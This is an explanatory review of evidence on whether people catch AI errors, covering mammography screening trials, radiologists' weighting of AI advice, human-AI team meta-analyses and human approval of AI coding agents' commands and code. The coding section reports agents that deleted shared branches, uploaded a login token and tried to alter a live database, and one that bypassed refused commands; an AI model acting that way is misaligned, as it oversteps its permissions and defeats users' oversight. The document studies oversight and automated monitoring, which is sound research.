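The alerts provide a check that doesn't rely on the adjustment. The 204 cancers that followed an accepted alert amount to 0.8 per 1,000 women in the AI group, close to the adjusted difference of 1.0. Eisemann and colleagues write that these cancers would otherwise have been missed. This may slightly overstate the benefit, because each woman had a second reader who might have spotted some of them. Still, the count makes a real benefit likely.

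Radiologists may have overlooked some cancers because they trusted the "normal" tags, much as readers in Alberdi's experiment overlooked cancers that CAD had left unmarked. They found 20 cancers among 154,891 tagged mammograms in the AI group, and 25 among 107,164 mammograms with the same tag in the other group. At the second group's rate, they would have found 36 in the AI group, 16 more than they did. But these numbers are so small that the difference is only just larger than chance would usually produce, and the radiologists' choice of viewer could also have affected it. Even if the tags did lead radiologists to miss cancers, the alerts helped them find many more.

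Finding those 20 cancers also took a lot of work. Radiologists recalled 1,905 women with "normal" tags to find them, or 95 women for each cancer. They spent an average of 39 seconds on a tagged mammogram, so a single reader would need about 84 hours per cancer found. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read the tagged mammograms in the AI group, detection would still have been 16.7% higher than in the group without AI, and recalls would have been 15% lower.

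### Hiding the AI from readers, or removing the readers

In ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study of 55,581 women, two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's output, and the AI scored it separately. If either radiologist was suspicious or the score exceeded a preset threshold, the case went to a consensus discussion, where the radiologists had the AI's information. Because every woman had all three readings, the researchers could compare different combinations of readings for the same women.

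One radiologist plus the AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists (plausible range 0 to 9%) and made 4% fewer recalls, according to a summary by Eisemann and colleagues. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a 2026 review, reports that the AI with no initial human reader found about 2% fewer cancers than two radiologists. Adding one radiologist to the AI therefore raised the number of cancers found by about 6%. The radiologist found these cancers, which the AI had missed, by working independently rather than reviewing the AI's output, so automation bias could not affect that first reading.

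In a newer study in Córdoba, Spain, the AI system automatically labelled about two-thirds of the mammograms as normal, and radiologists read only the rest. OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis for Breast* describes how two radiologists read each remaining mammogram with AI support. According to the abstract on cancer.fr (2026), the workload fell by 63.6% and detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000, but recalls rose by 14.8%, which was too much to pass the study's non-inferiority test. Human review could not catch any of the system's errors on the mammograms that nobody read, but overall detection still rose because the gains on the other mammograms were larger than the losses on these.

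In *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening in multiple workflow settings*, British researchers tested a more cautious arrangement. Two people read every mammogram and a third settled disagreements, all without seeing the AI's result. If they decided against recall but the AI had flagged the case, a panel of two or three senior readers reviewed it with the suspicious areas marked. The AI could therefore add recalls but not prevent any.

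When MASAI's final results came out, it was still the only randomised trial of AI in mammography screening to have reported results, and no other appears to have reported any since. The Norwegian Institute of Public Health's *AIMS Norway* describes a randomised comparison of radiologists with AI against two radiologists without it. CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that England launched a much larger trial in November 2026, with nearly 700,000 women over three years.

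### What changed since CAD?

CAD already marked most cancers, but it also marked about 80% of healthy mammograms in the British trial with 50 readers. Lång and colleagues cite earlier studies in which Transpara gave its highest score to 87 to 90% of the cancers that screening had found, but to only about a tenth of all mammograms. The comparison is rough because the two sets of cancers differ, but Transpara produced far fewer false alarms.

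Fewer false alarms give radiologists more reason to take each warning seriously. In American clinics, about one CAD mark in 400 was on a cancer. In PRAIM, about one alert in 11 led to a cancer diagnosis. In the first part of MASAI, more than one in four of the women whom the software flagged as extra high risk had cancer (136 of 490). A radiologist who dismissed these warnings as readily as CAD marks would soon learn from biopsy results that this was a mistake.

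The newer software may also be better at finding cancers that people overlook. Transpara's developers trained and tested it partly on earlier mammograms showing visible cancers that radiologists had missed. Invasive lobular cancers, which are often hard to see on a mammogram, may be an exception. In MASAI, radiologists found 31 of them with AI and 40 without it. A smaller Spanish study found a similar pattern, but the difference could be due to chance.

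Better software can explain only part of the improvement, because results also depend on how the software is used. MASAI's designers wanted to "take advantage of the bias introduced by AI", as Lång and colleagues put it. People miss more targets when targets are rare, and only about one woman in 200 has a cancer that screening finds. The designers put the riskiest mammograms in a separate list, in which one woman in 14 had cancer. They hoped this would make radiologists more alert on that list and less inclined to recall healthy women on the other. The results fit this idea, but more accurate marks from the software could have produced the same gain.

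There is only weak evidence for the popular explanation that recent trials went better because radiologists read the images before seeing the AI's marks. In MASAI, radiologists knew the risk score before they looked at the images, so the AI had already influenced them. In the Milan experiment, radiologists followed wrong suggestions about as often when they had read the mammogram first. In the smaller Spanish study, which used the same version of Transpara as MASAI, two radiologists read with the AI's marks visible from the start (*Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*). Hernström and colleagues report that detection in that study rose from 5.7 to 8.1 per 1,000, while recalls rose from 6.2% to 6.6%. The study compared these women with similar women screened earlier, which is less reliable than a randomised trial, but the result suggests that hiding the marks at first is not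 essential. A more certain advantage of PRAIM's delayed alerts is that radiologists never have to deal with a warning about something they have already noticed.

Involving more than one person probably helped more, particularly with false alarms. American radiologists using CAD usually decided alone what to do about each mark. In the European programmes, radiologists could discuss a doubtful finding with colleagues before recalling anyone. In MASAI they held 2,023 such discussions in the AI group, and in PRAIM the consensus conference dismissed about half of the cases in which a radiologist had accepted an alert. Radiologists can also reject correct warnings in these discussions, but the discussions help explain why detecting more cancers did not lead to many more recalls.

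American radiologists in the large CAD studies also started from a higher recall rate, 9 to 13% of women, compared with about 2% for Swedish radiologists in MASAI. Radiologists who already recall most women with a doubtful finding have less to gain from software that picks out the most suspicious ones. This may partly explain why the same kind of help appears more useful in Sweden, although nobody has tested it.

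Only a trial that varied one feature at a time could separate these explanations. ScreenTrustCAD hid the AI's output from the initial readers and raised cancer detection by 4%, while MASAI showed it to them and raised detection by 29%. If automation bias did serious harm, one would expect MASAI to have the smaller gain. But the two studies used different software and thresholds, so this is only weak evidence that showing the AI's output does more good than harm.

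### How many of the AI's errors did people catch?

None of these trials reports a catch rate. Radiologists clearly rejected many false alarms. In MASAI, they were told to recall every woman the software flagged as extra high risk, except for obvious false alarms, but they recalled only 38.9% of these women, and the share of healthy women recalled hardly changed. But these figures don't show how many of the dismissed warnings were correct.

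The AI's misses are harder to count. When the software gives a cancer a low score and the radiologist also misses it, it may appear later as an interval cancer, along with cancers that were not yet visible at screening. The six cancers that radiologists found among women with scores of 1 to 7 could therefore be most of the visible cancers in that group or only a few. A radiologist who reads 5,000 mammograms a year with MASAI's mix of scores would find fewer than one such cancer a year, so radiologists have almost no chance to learn what the software's misses look like.

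Lång told Allegretto that her team is reviewing the interval cancers to see which were visible in retrospect. The team is also running the same AI on mammograms from the group screened without it, to compare radiologists who saw a low score with radiologists who judged equally low-scoring mammograms unaided. If the radiologists who saw the score recalled fewer of the women with cancer, the difference would be the first good estimate of automation bias from a randomised screening trial.

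In the meantime, the best evidence on catching errors comes from test sets. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* compared how second readers responded to first opinions from an AI and from a person. When the first opinion was wrong, the odds that second readers reached the right final decision were about twice as high if it came from the AI. They may have been more willing to disagree with a machine than with a colleague. Despite this higher catch rate, overall accuracy was lower with the AI as first reader (80.8% against 85.0%) because it raised more false alarms. The Córdoba system, by contrast, found more cancers with no human check on most mammograms.

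We also can't tell from the trials what happens after years of use. In MASAI, the increase in detection was 20% among the first 80,000 women and 29% in the whole trial. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists learned to use the AI and came to trust it as they saw the results of their recalls, although chance could explain the change. The benefit showed no sign of fading over the trial's 20 months. But Lång and colleagues warn that evidence of safety could lead radiologists to rely on the AI too much. The number of cancers found could then stay high for a while because the software finds most of them, and the first sign of trouble would be a rise in interval cancers among women with low scores.

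## How often do people overrule an AI that is right?

In the most detailed study, NHS readers overruled the AI on less than 2% of its correct outputs, but on about a fifth of the cancers it correctly recalled. The first figure is low because nearly all the correct outputs were normal results for healthy women, which readers had little reason to dispute. In experiments on other tasks, people also reject correct advice. When the AI is better at the task than they are, they usually lose more accuracy this way than they gain by catching its errors.

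### What a panel did with an AI's recalls

*Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) used the mammograms of 50,000 women from two London screening centres to test what would have happened if Google's AI had replaced the second reader. The study paired the first reader's original decision with either the original second reader's decision or the AI's. One centre sends only disagreements to arbitration, while the other sends every woman either reader wants to recall. This produced 8,732 cases for arbitration, which 22 readers judged in pairs.

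The AI passed its non-inferiority test. After arbitration, sensitivity was 49.2% with the AI as second reader and 48.0% with two human readers, and specificity was 96.8% and 96.5%, respectively. Sensitivity was this low because the researchers followed the women for 39 months and counted even cancers found at the next screening as misses. Replacing the second reader with the AI led to 53% more arbitrations but still saved about 40% of the reading time, assuming that an arbitration takes five times as long as a single reading.

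The long follow-up also shows which of the AI's recalls the panels were right to reject. Some of the counts below are calculated from percentages.

| What happened to the woman | Women | Recalled by the AI | Of these, rejected by the panel |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cancer found at that screening | 352 | 332 | 13 (4%) |
| Interval cancer | 136 | about 37 | 28 (76%) |
| Cancer found at the next screening | 235 | about 68 | 52 (76%) |
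| No cancer | 44,879 | 3,124 | 2,307 (74%) |

The panels rejected 74% of the AI's false alarms, but also 93 (21%) of the roughly 437 cancers it had recalled. They were good at recognising the cancers that the original readers had also found. But they rejected the AI's recalls of women with a later cancer about as often as its recalls of healthy women, so their review did not help tell these two groups apart. The AI distinguished them better, recalling 28% of the women with a later cancer and 7% of the healthy women.

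Arbitration removed most of the AI's advantage in finding cancers early. Before arbitration, the first reader and the AI together recalled 124 of the 371 women later found to have cancer, compared with 51 for two human readers. After arbitration, the numbers fell to 31 and 21.

Human review looks very effective if every error counts the same, but it caught few of the cancers the AI missed. The first reader and the panel together cut the number of wrong outputs from about 3,400 to 1,800. They caught 68% of the AI's errors and made 1.7% of its correct outputs wrong. Nearly all the errors they caught were false alarms. The AI missed 286 cancers, most of which nobody noticed at the time, and people recalled only 12 of the women who had them.

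### Was the panel wrong to reject those cancers?

For 84 of the 93 rejected cancers, Warren and colleagues could compare the AI's marks with the cancer's location. In 36 cases, the AI had marked only the wrong place. The panel was right to dismiss those marks, even though further tests might have found the cancer by luck. In the other 48, at least one mark was on a cancer. Some of these cancers may have been too small for further tests to confirm, so arbitration probably prevented fewer than 93 early diagnoses.

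Accepting all the AI's recalls would also have meant recalling the 2,307 healthy women, or about 25 for each of the 93 cancers. That is better than the 157 extra recalls per cancer that Fenton's team estimated for CAD. But it would have raised the recall rate from 3.9% to about 9%, and a screening programme short of radiologists could hardly handle that many recalls.

The panels' task was hard because only about one in 15 of the cases they saw had cancer. The AI also displayed its marks without a score, so a near-certain finding looked the same as a borderline one. It placed an average of 1.27 false marks in the cancer cases that panels rejected, compared with 0.52 in all cancer cases. Panels that could see one mark was wrong may have trusted the others less.

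The panels were sceptical of any cancer that only one reader had noticed, which could explain the rejections without any prejudice against machines. They also rejected 24 of the 36 cancers that, by subtraction, the first reader alone had recalled in the AI version of the workflow. The AI had not flagged these 36, which may have made the panels more sceptical of them.

Only one of the 22 readers had used AI before, and readers may reject fewer recalls as they get used to it. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists as their hospital system introduced an AI that looks for blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the scans it flagged at first, but only 12% by the second year. They may have learned to recognise its correct findings, or they may have stopped checking so carefully. Some radiologists rejected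 half of the flagged scans and others almost none. Unless their patients differed greatly, some must have been rejecting too many or too few.

### Why good advice did not help radiologists

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, studied how people weigh an AI's predictions against their own judgment. In their experiment, 227 professional radiologists judged chest X-rays from a set of 324 patients. Each radiologist worked with and without the AI's predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history, such as the doctor's notes and laboratory results. Some judged the same patients in all four conditions, at least two weeks apart, so the researchers could see how the AI's predictions changed a radiologist's judgment of the same patient.

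For each abnormality, the radiologists gave a probability that it was present and said whether they would follow it up. Most chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers compared these answers with the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists. "Accuracy" here therefore means agreement with experts, which is weaker evidence than a biopsy. The results were similar when the researchers defined the correct answer in other ways.

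The AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions moved their estimates 18% closer to the AI's, but did not make them more accurate on average. Their accuracy improved when the AI confidently predicted that an abnormality was absent, and fell when its prediction was uncertain. Access to the AI also made radiologists more accurate when they would otherwise have been uncertain, but less accurate when they would otherwise have been confident, and mostly right, that there was no abnormality.

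Agarwal and colleagues explain this with a model of how people combine evidence. It uses odds, the probability that a condition is present divided by the probability that it is absent. New evidence should multiply the odds by a number called the likelihood ratio, which says how much more common that evidence is in people who have the condition. With logarithms, the multiplication becomes a sum:

log(final odds) = b × log(likelihood ratio of the AI's prediction) + d × log(odds from the radiologist's own evidence)

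An ideal radiologist would have b and d both equal to 1, and would count only what the AI's prediction adds to what they already know. The estimates were 0.26 for b and 0.88 for d, so the radiologists gave the AI's evidence much less weight than their own. When the AI's evidence should have multiplied the odds by 10, they multiplied them by about 1.8.

This first mistake, underweighting the AI, explains why good advice helped so little, but not why it sometimes did harm. A radiologist who adjusts too little in response to good advice still does better than one who ignores it. The researchers attributed the harm to a second mistake. The radiologists treated the AI's prediction as independent of what they had already seen, although both came from the same X-ray.

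### How double counting works

Suppose one patient in ten has a condition, so the odds are 1 to 9. A radiologist sees a shadow that is six times as common in patients with the condition. The odds rise to 6 to 9, a probability of 40%. Then the AI flags the patient, and its flags are also six times as common in patients with the condition.

If the AI's flag is based only on the same shadow, it adds no information, and the probability is still 40%. But a radiologist who treats the flag as new evidence counts the shadow twice, multiplying the odds by six again to get 36 to 9, or 80%.

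In this example, underweighting the AI reduces the error from counting the same evidence twice. With a weight of 0.26, the second factor of six shrinks to about 1.6, and the radiologist ends up at 52% instead of 80%. Simply persuading radiologists to trust the AI more could therefore make their estimates worse, because they would give more weight to evidence they had already used.

Double counting can even move people in the wrong direction. Suppose the AI gives the same patient a 30% chance of having the condition. If the AI usually gives higher scores when such a shadow turns out to be the condition, the radiologist should lower their estimate below 40%. A radiologist who ignores the overlap instead compares 30% with the 10% of all patients who have the condition, and raises the estimate. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that ignoring the overlap would point radiologists in the wrong direction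 in 22.5% of assessments. In those cases, seeing the AI's prediction moved radiologists' estimates about 4 percentage points further from the experts' answer.

The model was not in the researchers' preregistered plan, and it describes average behaviour. About 48% of the radiologists did better with the AI. But another experiment, *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), also found that people underweight AI advice.

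A person can give an AI too little weight on average and still follow it when it is wrong, particularly if its mistake fits something they had half noticed. These results are therefore compatible with the mammography experiments in which readers deferred to wrong output. The test sets also differ. In some of those experiments a third or half of the AI's outputs were wrong, so it made sense to give the AI little weight, and any deference was easy to notice. The errors people make by ignoring an AI are easier to see when it is better than most of its reviewers.

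Agarwal and colleagues calculated who should decide each case if people keep making these mistakes. For one common abnormality, people should be involved in at most about half of the cases, however harmful a missed diagnosis is, and usually without seeing the AI's prediction. The AI should decide the rest alone. One of the researchers, Pranav Rajpurkar, and the physician Eric Topol also argued for separating the roles of radiologists and AI in an editorial that RSNA (2025) summarised. Another member of the team, Alex Moehring, argues that a slightly weaker AI can be more useful to a person if it learns from information the person doesn't have, because the person then has less to double count, according to Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*.

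### Do people make AI worse at other tasks?

The 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues suggests that the radiologists were not unusual. Across experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone, by an average of 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). The combination outperformed people alone on tasks where people were better than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone on tasks where the AI was better.

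That loss implies that when the AI was better at the task, people typically spoiled more of its correct answers than they fixed wrong ones. On a task with right and wrong answers, this is the only way a person's final decisions can be less accurate than the AI's. Participants still did better than they would have alone, by 0.74 standard deviations, so they did use the AI's advice, but not enough.

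The losses came from tasks in which people chose between fixed options, where the average was −0.27. In tasks where people created something, such as writing, combinations did better than either alone by 0.19, but this gain is based on only 34 of the 370 comparisons and could be chance. Approving or rejecting an AI's output is a choice between fixed options, so −0.27 is the more relevant figure for human review. Telling people how confident the AI was, or explaining its answer, made no significant difference.

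The average is only a rough guide, because researchers chose the tasks, and these may not resemble the ones that organisations give to people and AI. The comparison is also slightly unfair, because the better of two measured scores tends to be the luckier one.

### Has stronger AI changed the result?

AI has improved a great deal since 2023, which could make human review more or less useful. Better AI might give clearer explanations and so be easier to check. But it also outperforms people on more tasks, and on tasks where the AI was better, people and AI together did worse than the AI alone.

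The evidence shows no steady trend. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the 2024 meta-analysis found no overall loss or gain among studies from 2022 and 2023. That suggested progress, but the 2026 analysis of generative AI by Vaccaro and colleagues found a loss of 0.35 (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.52). The confidence intervals for the two meta-analyses overlap, so we can't say that the problem has become worse. But the two share almost no studies and cover very different kinds of AI, so their agreement is good evidence that the loss is real.

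The newer analysis includes only peer-reviewed work, so many of its studies probably tested models weaker than today's. It also relies on AI agents to find and read the papers, and the researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work. Its most useful new result is that combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task. In 2024, only three experiments had fixed such a division in advance, too few to show whether it helped. The new result is only a correlation, but it fits Agarwal's finding that radiologists and AI did better working separately than together.

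Medicine shows a similar pattern with language models. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed studies of clinicians using them and found that clinicians with AI did not always do better than the AI alone. It describes the evidence as preliminary and highly uncertain.

### Do experiments leave out what real reviewers know?

Reviewers at work can know things that an experiment leaves out. A doctor may know the patient's history, and a manager may know why an unusual invoice is legitimate. If the AI lacks that information, an override that looks harmful in an experiment might be correct in practice.

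In Agarwal's experiment, radiologists saw the clinical history in half of the conditions, and the AI never did. The history moved the radiologists' estimates 4% closer to the experts' answer. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best possible combination of the AI and a radiologist who had the history would have scored 0.88, compared with 0.85 for the AI alone. But having the history did not make radiologists detectably better at using the AI, because they lost the benefit of the history when they combined it with the AI's prediction.

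The experimental setting probably did not make the radiologists careless. They did about as well as the hospital radiologists who had originally diagnosed the same patients, and offering some participants a bonus for accuracy made no significant difference.

For many women, the NHS panels could also see a previous mammogram, which the AI could not. Of the 93 women with cancer whose recall the panels wrongly rejected, 75% had an earlier mammogram, compared with about 51% of all the women who went to arbitration in the AI version. An area that has not changed in three years is usually harmless, so panels may have dismissed some slow-growing cancers after comparing the images. However, the earlier images probably also helped them reject many of the 2,307 false alarms. Working out whether they helped or harmed overall would require seeing what the same panels decided without them.

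A better objection is that most experiments give people little chance to learn when to trust the AI. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis. A typical study had one session of about 30 tasks, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. Only 10 of the papers included conditions that gave participants this feedback.

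People and AI together did slightly better than the better of the two alone in the conditions with this feedback (0.12), and worse in those without it (−0.17). The difference was larger when the AI also explained its answers (0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without). It makes sense that explanations help only people who can find out whether such explanations tend to be right. But no study had varied the feedback, and the overall difference could still be due to chance, so Berger and colleagues call for experiments that vary it.

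If reviewers need feedback, many real jobs are no better than the experiments. A mammogram reader who accepts a false alarm from the AI soon learns of the mistake from follow-up tests. But a reader who rejects a correct recall may hear nothing for three years, and then only if someone traces the cancer back to the old mammogram. This imbalance could teach readers to reject more of the AI's recalls than they should.

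## Do people catch the errors of AI coding agents?

In experiments with planted errors, people caught fewer than half of the errors AI coding agents made. Paid testers stopped about one in seven dangerous commands. Programmers fixed about two in five hidden defects in finished code, and when they missed one, they were usually still confident about the code. People did better in an experiment with an everyday assistant, where its actions were described plainly and many of them were unwanted.

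### Commands and code

A coding agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out programming tasks. The user describes a goal, such as fixing a bug, and the agent reads files, edits them and runs commands until the task seems finished. In a 2025 survey by the programming site Stack Overflow, 31% of developers used agents, and in a smaller follow-up in April 2026, 59% did (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, *From Delegation to Action Approval*, 2026).

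The user has two chances to catch a mistake. While the agent works, the user approves or rejects each request to run a command or change a file. Afterwards, the user can read and test the finished code. Faulty code does no harm until someone runs it, and programmers can usually restore an earlier version. But a command takes effect at once and may leave no trace in the code.

In *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, describes agents inside the company that did more than their users intended. One misread an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of work) from a shared code store. Another uploaded an engineer's login token to an internal computing cluster, and a third tried to alter a live database. Each agent was trying to complete its task, so a harmful request can look like a sensible next step.

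### One dangerous command per tester

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports the largest experiment on permission requests. A research vendor had 1,053 paid professional testers do coding work with the agent in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission request displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran if they did. Anthropic also tested the same commands on an automated check, an AI system that judges commands before they run.

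The testers stopped 143 of the commands (13.6%) and the check stopped 937 (89%). Anthropic reported that the check stopped 800 commands that testers approved, while testers stopped only 6 that the check allowed. The other numbers follow by subtraction:

| | Tester stopped it | Tester approved it | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Check stopped it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Check allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
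| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the check missed, or about 5%. If testers' misses were independent of the check's, they would have caught about 16 of them, or 13.6%, the same share as they caught overall. A tester and the check together would have missed 10.4% of commands, compared with 11.0% for the check alone and 86.4% for a tester alone.

Testers decided without a verdict from the check, so they cannot have missed these commands by deferring to it. More likely, the commands the check missed also looked harmless to people, just as unaided readers missed many of the cancers that CAD missed. Chance would rarely produce a gap this large among 1,053 unrelated commands. But Anthropic did not report how many different commands it used, and if most of the check's misses came from one or two of them, the 5% is weak evidence about other commands.

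The catch rate was also lower in longer sessions. Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests. Each tester met only one such command, so this compares different people rather than the same people over time. If the researchers didn't choose the moment at random, testers who got through many requests may have been less careful to begin with. The overall rate of 13.6% is much closer to 17% than to 5%, which suggests that most testers met the command fairly early. Programmers who handle hundreds of requests a day may therefore catch a smaller share.

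### Would programmers do better on their own projects?

Real users may catch more errors than the testers did. The testers were not working on their own code, so a deleted file would not have affected them. They may also have assumed, correctly, that nothing in a test environment could do real damage. Someone who knows a project is more likely to notice when a command uses the wrong database.

But the planted commands were easier to recognise in one respect, because they were clearly dangerous, whereas the agents in Anthropic's own incidents took steps that fitted the task. The testers also knew that someone was evaluating them, which tends to make people more careful.

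Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result, because it was testing its own product and published the study to explain why most users would no longer see permission requests by default. An independent replication would therefore be useful, but the gap between 13.6% and 89% is too large for small flaws in the design to explain. The comparison leaves out false alarms, since it gives no harmful override rate for the testers or for the check on the same sessions.

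Anthropic also had an AI model grade the harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review. In sessions where users approved commands themselves, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of sessions with the automated check. This fits the experiment, but users chose their own mode, and those who approved commands themselves may have been doing riskier work. Both percentages also depend on which sessions the safety system flagged.

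Despite these results, Anthropic recommends that people review the agent's actions when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems. Anthropic also wrote in the earlier post that the check was no replacement for careful human review of such changes. This advice is consistent with the experiment if people review a few important commands much more carefully than a command in a long series of routine ones. That seems likely, but the study did not test it.

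### What do approval rates show?

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests, and the figure in the earlier post was 93%. These rates don't show that users are careless, because a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of commands if 97% were fine. The experiment is more informative because everyone agrees that the planted command should have been rejected.

Users reject 39% of the plans an agent presents for approval but only 3% of its permission requests, so they do not approve everything out of habit. These rates don't measure how many errors users catch, because a user can reject a good plan when they prefer another approach or have just thought of a new requirement. Plans also come less often than permission requests, and a user can judge a plan without working out what a command does.

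Even the 3% of commands that users reject may be mostly harmless. Suppose, for illustration, that one command in 1,000 is dangerous and users catch 13.6% of those. If users reject 30 commands in every 1,000, they reject about 220 for each dangerous one they stop. Most of those rejections may still be reasonable, since a harmless command can waste time.

Many users also choose settings that reduce the number of permission requests they see. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that automatically approves some shell commands, and many of these rules were broad enough to let the agent run almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission requests switched off, which makes the catch rate for commands in those sessions zero, however careful the user is.

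Programmers give similar accounts of their own habits. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered questions about permission requests, 48% said they read them carefully, 34% skim them and 21% approve them by default (they could choose more than one answer). A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeats the purpose of using an agent to save time.

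People who reject a command also may not know whether the agent is complying. Another interviewee refused several requests while debugging. The agent then stopped asking and continued another way, and the interviewee could not tell whether the new approach avoided what they had refused.

### Careful about code, less careful about commands

Programmers who read an agent's code closely may not be any stricter than others about its commands. Wu and colleagues asked 203 developers about both. Of the 105 who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without a close look, compared with 67% of the others. The difference could easily be chance.

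The developers were least strict about letting the agent use the internet or other connected services, which 36% often approved without close review, and most strict about letting it read passwords and other sensitive files (21%). Those who inspected the lines the agent had changed were also stricter about several kinds of risky action. Developers who gave the agent more independence checked its requests less and did not make up for it with other safeguards.

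Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how much and how long people had used agents. Developers who approve more actions without close review may have had more incidents to learn about; awareness itself probably doesn't make people careless. More worryingly, the 65 developers whose systems could cause physical, medical or operational harm reported approving six of the seven types of action less carefully than the others did.

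The survey's data are self-reported, and its sample is not representative. Wu and colleagues kept 203 of 583 submissions after removing duplicates, rushed answers and suspected bots. The survey is better evidence that checking code and checking commands are separate habits than of how common each habit is.

### When people stopped most unwanted actions

Catch rates are not always low when people approve actions one at a time. In one part of the experiment in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 34 people who did not work in software supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of emails, travel and purchases. They approved or denied each of 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for the day's tasks and 7 went beyond them.

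They blocked 60% of the unnecessary actions (the catch rate) and 6% of the necessary ones (the harmful override rate). Thirty of the 34 let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, an unrequested action that few people would mind. Excluding that action, the catch rate was 68%. Only 7 of the 34 allowed a public post announcing that the user was travelling.

These participants had several advantages over Anthropic's testers. Each request described the action in plain language, including the recipient or the amount of money. There were only 18 requests, too few for anyone to settle into a long routine. More than a third of the actions were unnecessary, and people find what they are looking for more easily when it is common. Participants spent only about eight seconds on each action, so lengthy checking does not explain their success. We cannot tell from Yan's study which advantage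 mattered most, and buying an unwanted lounge pass is a less serious error than deleting a database.

### Defects that pass the tests

The most detailed evidence on finished code comes from Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*. They asked 36 people with at least basic Python skills to complete six short programming tasks with an agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, and in two others it failed the supplied tests, so the problem was obvious. In the remaining two, it passed the tests but contained a hidden defect. Participants had to get the code through the tests before handing it over, but the instructions warned them that the tests covered only basic functions.

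Participants fixed 28 of 71 hidden defects (39%). In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed the defect (79%), they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were only slightly more confident when they had fixed the defect, so their confidence was a poor indicator of whether they had fixed it.

Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far participants got on each of the 71 tasks:

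| What participants did | Tasks |
| --- | --- |
| Checked something beyond the supplied tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

(They fixed the other two defects without a check aimed at a specific risk.)

Almost all participants checked the agent's work in some way. The most missed errors came from checks that could not have revealed the problem, such as running the supplied example again or asking the agent to check its own work. One task was to calculate what gym members owed, and the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. A test with a cancelled charge would not reveal this error, but a test with a charge and an equal refund would, because the code would return the full charge instead of zero. In five tasks, participants had a result on the screen that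 revealed the error but did not realise what it meant.

The 39% depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose. Participants fixed the refund defect in 9 of 12 attempts, but only 1 of 12 fixed the timetable defect, where code that merged overlapping classes also merged consecutive ones. Beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%. Experience with coding agents made no detectable difference.

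Participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it, though some of the extra time must have gone into the repair. Time pressure could therefore lower the catch rate considerably. One practitioner told Salerno and colleagues, about facing a three-hour deadline, "I'm not going to read anything."

### Does a visible failure make people more careful?

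After the first three tasks, participants saw how well their solutions had done. Their catch rate then rose from 28% (10 of 36) to 51% (18 of 35). Their checks were better targeted and they understood the results better, though they did not check more often. One said the feedback suggested "there might be a trap in the questions". Programmers seldom get such feedback at work, so the 28% rate may be closer to ordinary practice. The rise could also reflect experience with this kind of task.

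Dissanayake and colleagues also measured how often participants fixed a hidden defect after the agent's code had visibly failed its tests. Participants fixed it half the time (12 of 24) when it came in the next task, but in only 1 of 11 attempts (9%) when a task with correct code came in between. That one success may have restored their trust in the agent.

Fading alertness cannot easily explain all of this pattern. If a failure made people more careful for a while, their catch rate should later return to its usual level of around 39%, not fall far below it. Over the whole study, participants also caught hidden defects about as often before the visible failure as after it. The 9% figure comes from only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. However, the difference remained after they adjusted for task difficulty.

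The experiment could understate how well programmers catch errors, because nothing depended on the tasks, and one participant admitted to checking less for that reason. But it could also overstate it. Two-thirds of the agent's solutions were faulty, which should have made people more alert, and each task involved a single function, while real changes can span many files. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 69% of developers agreed that reading line by line could not keep up with the code that agents produce.

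### What programmers check instead of the code

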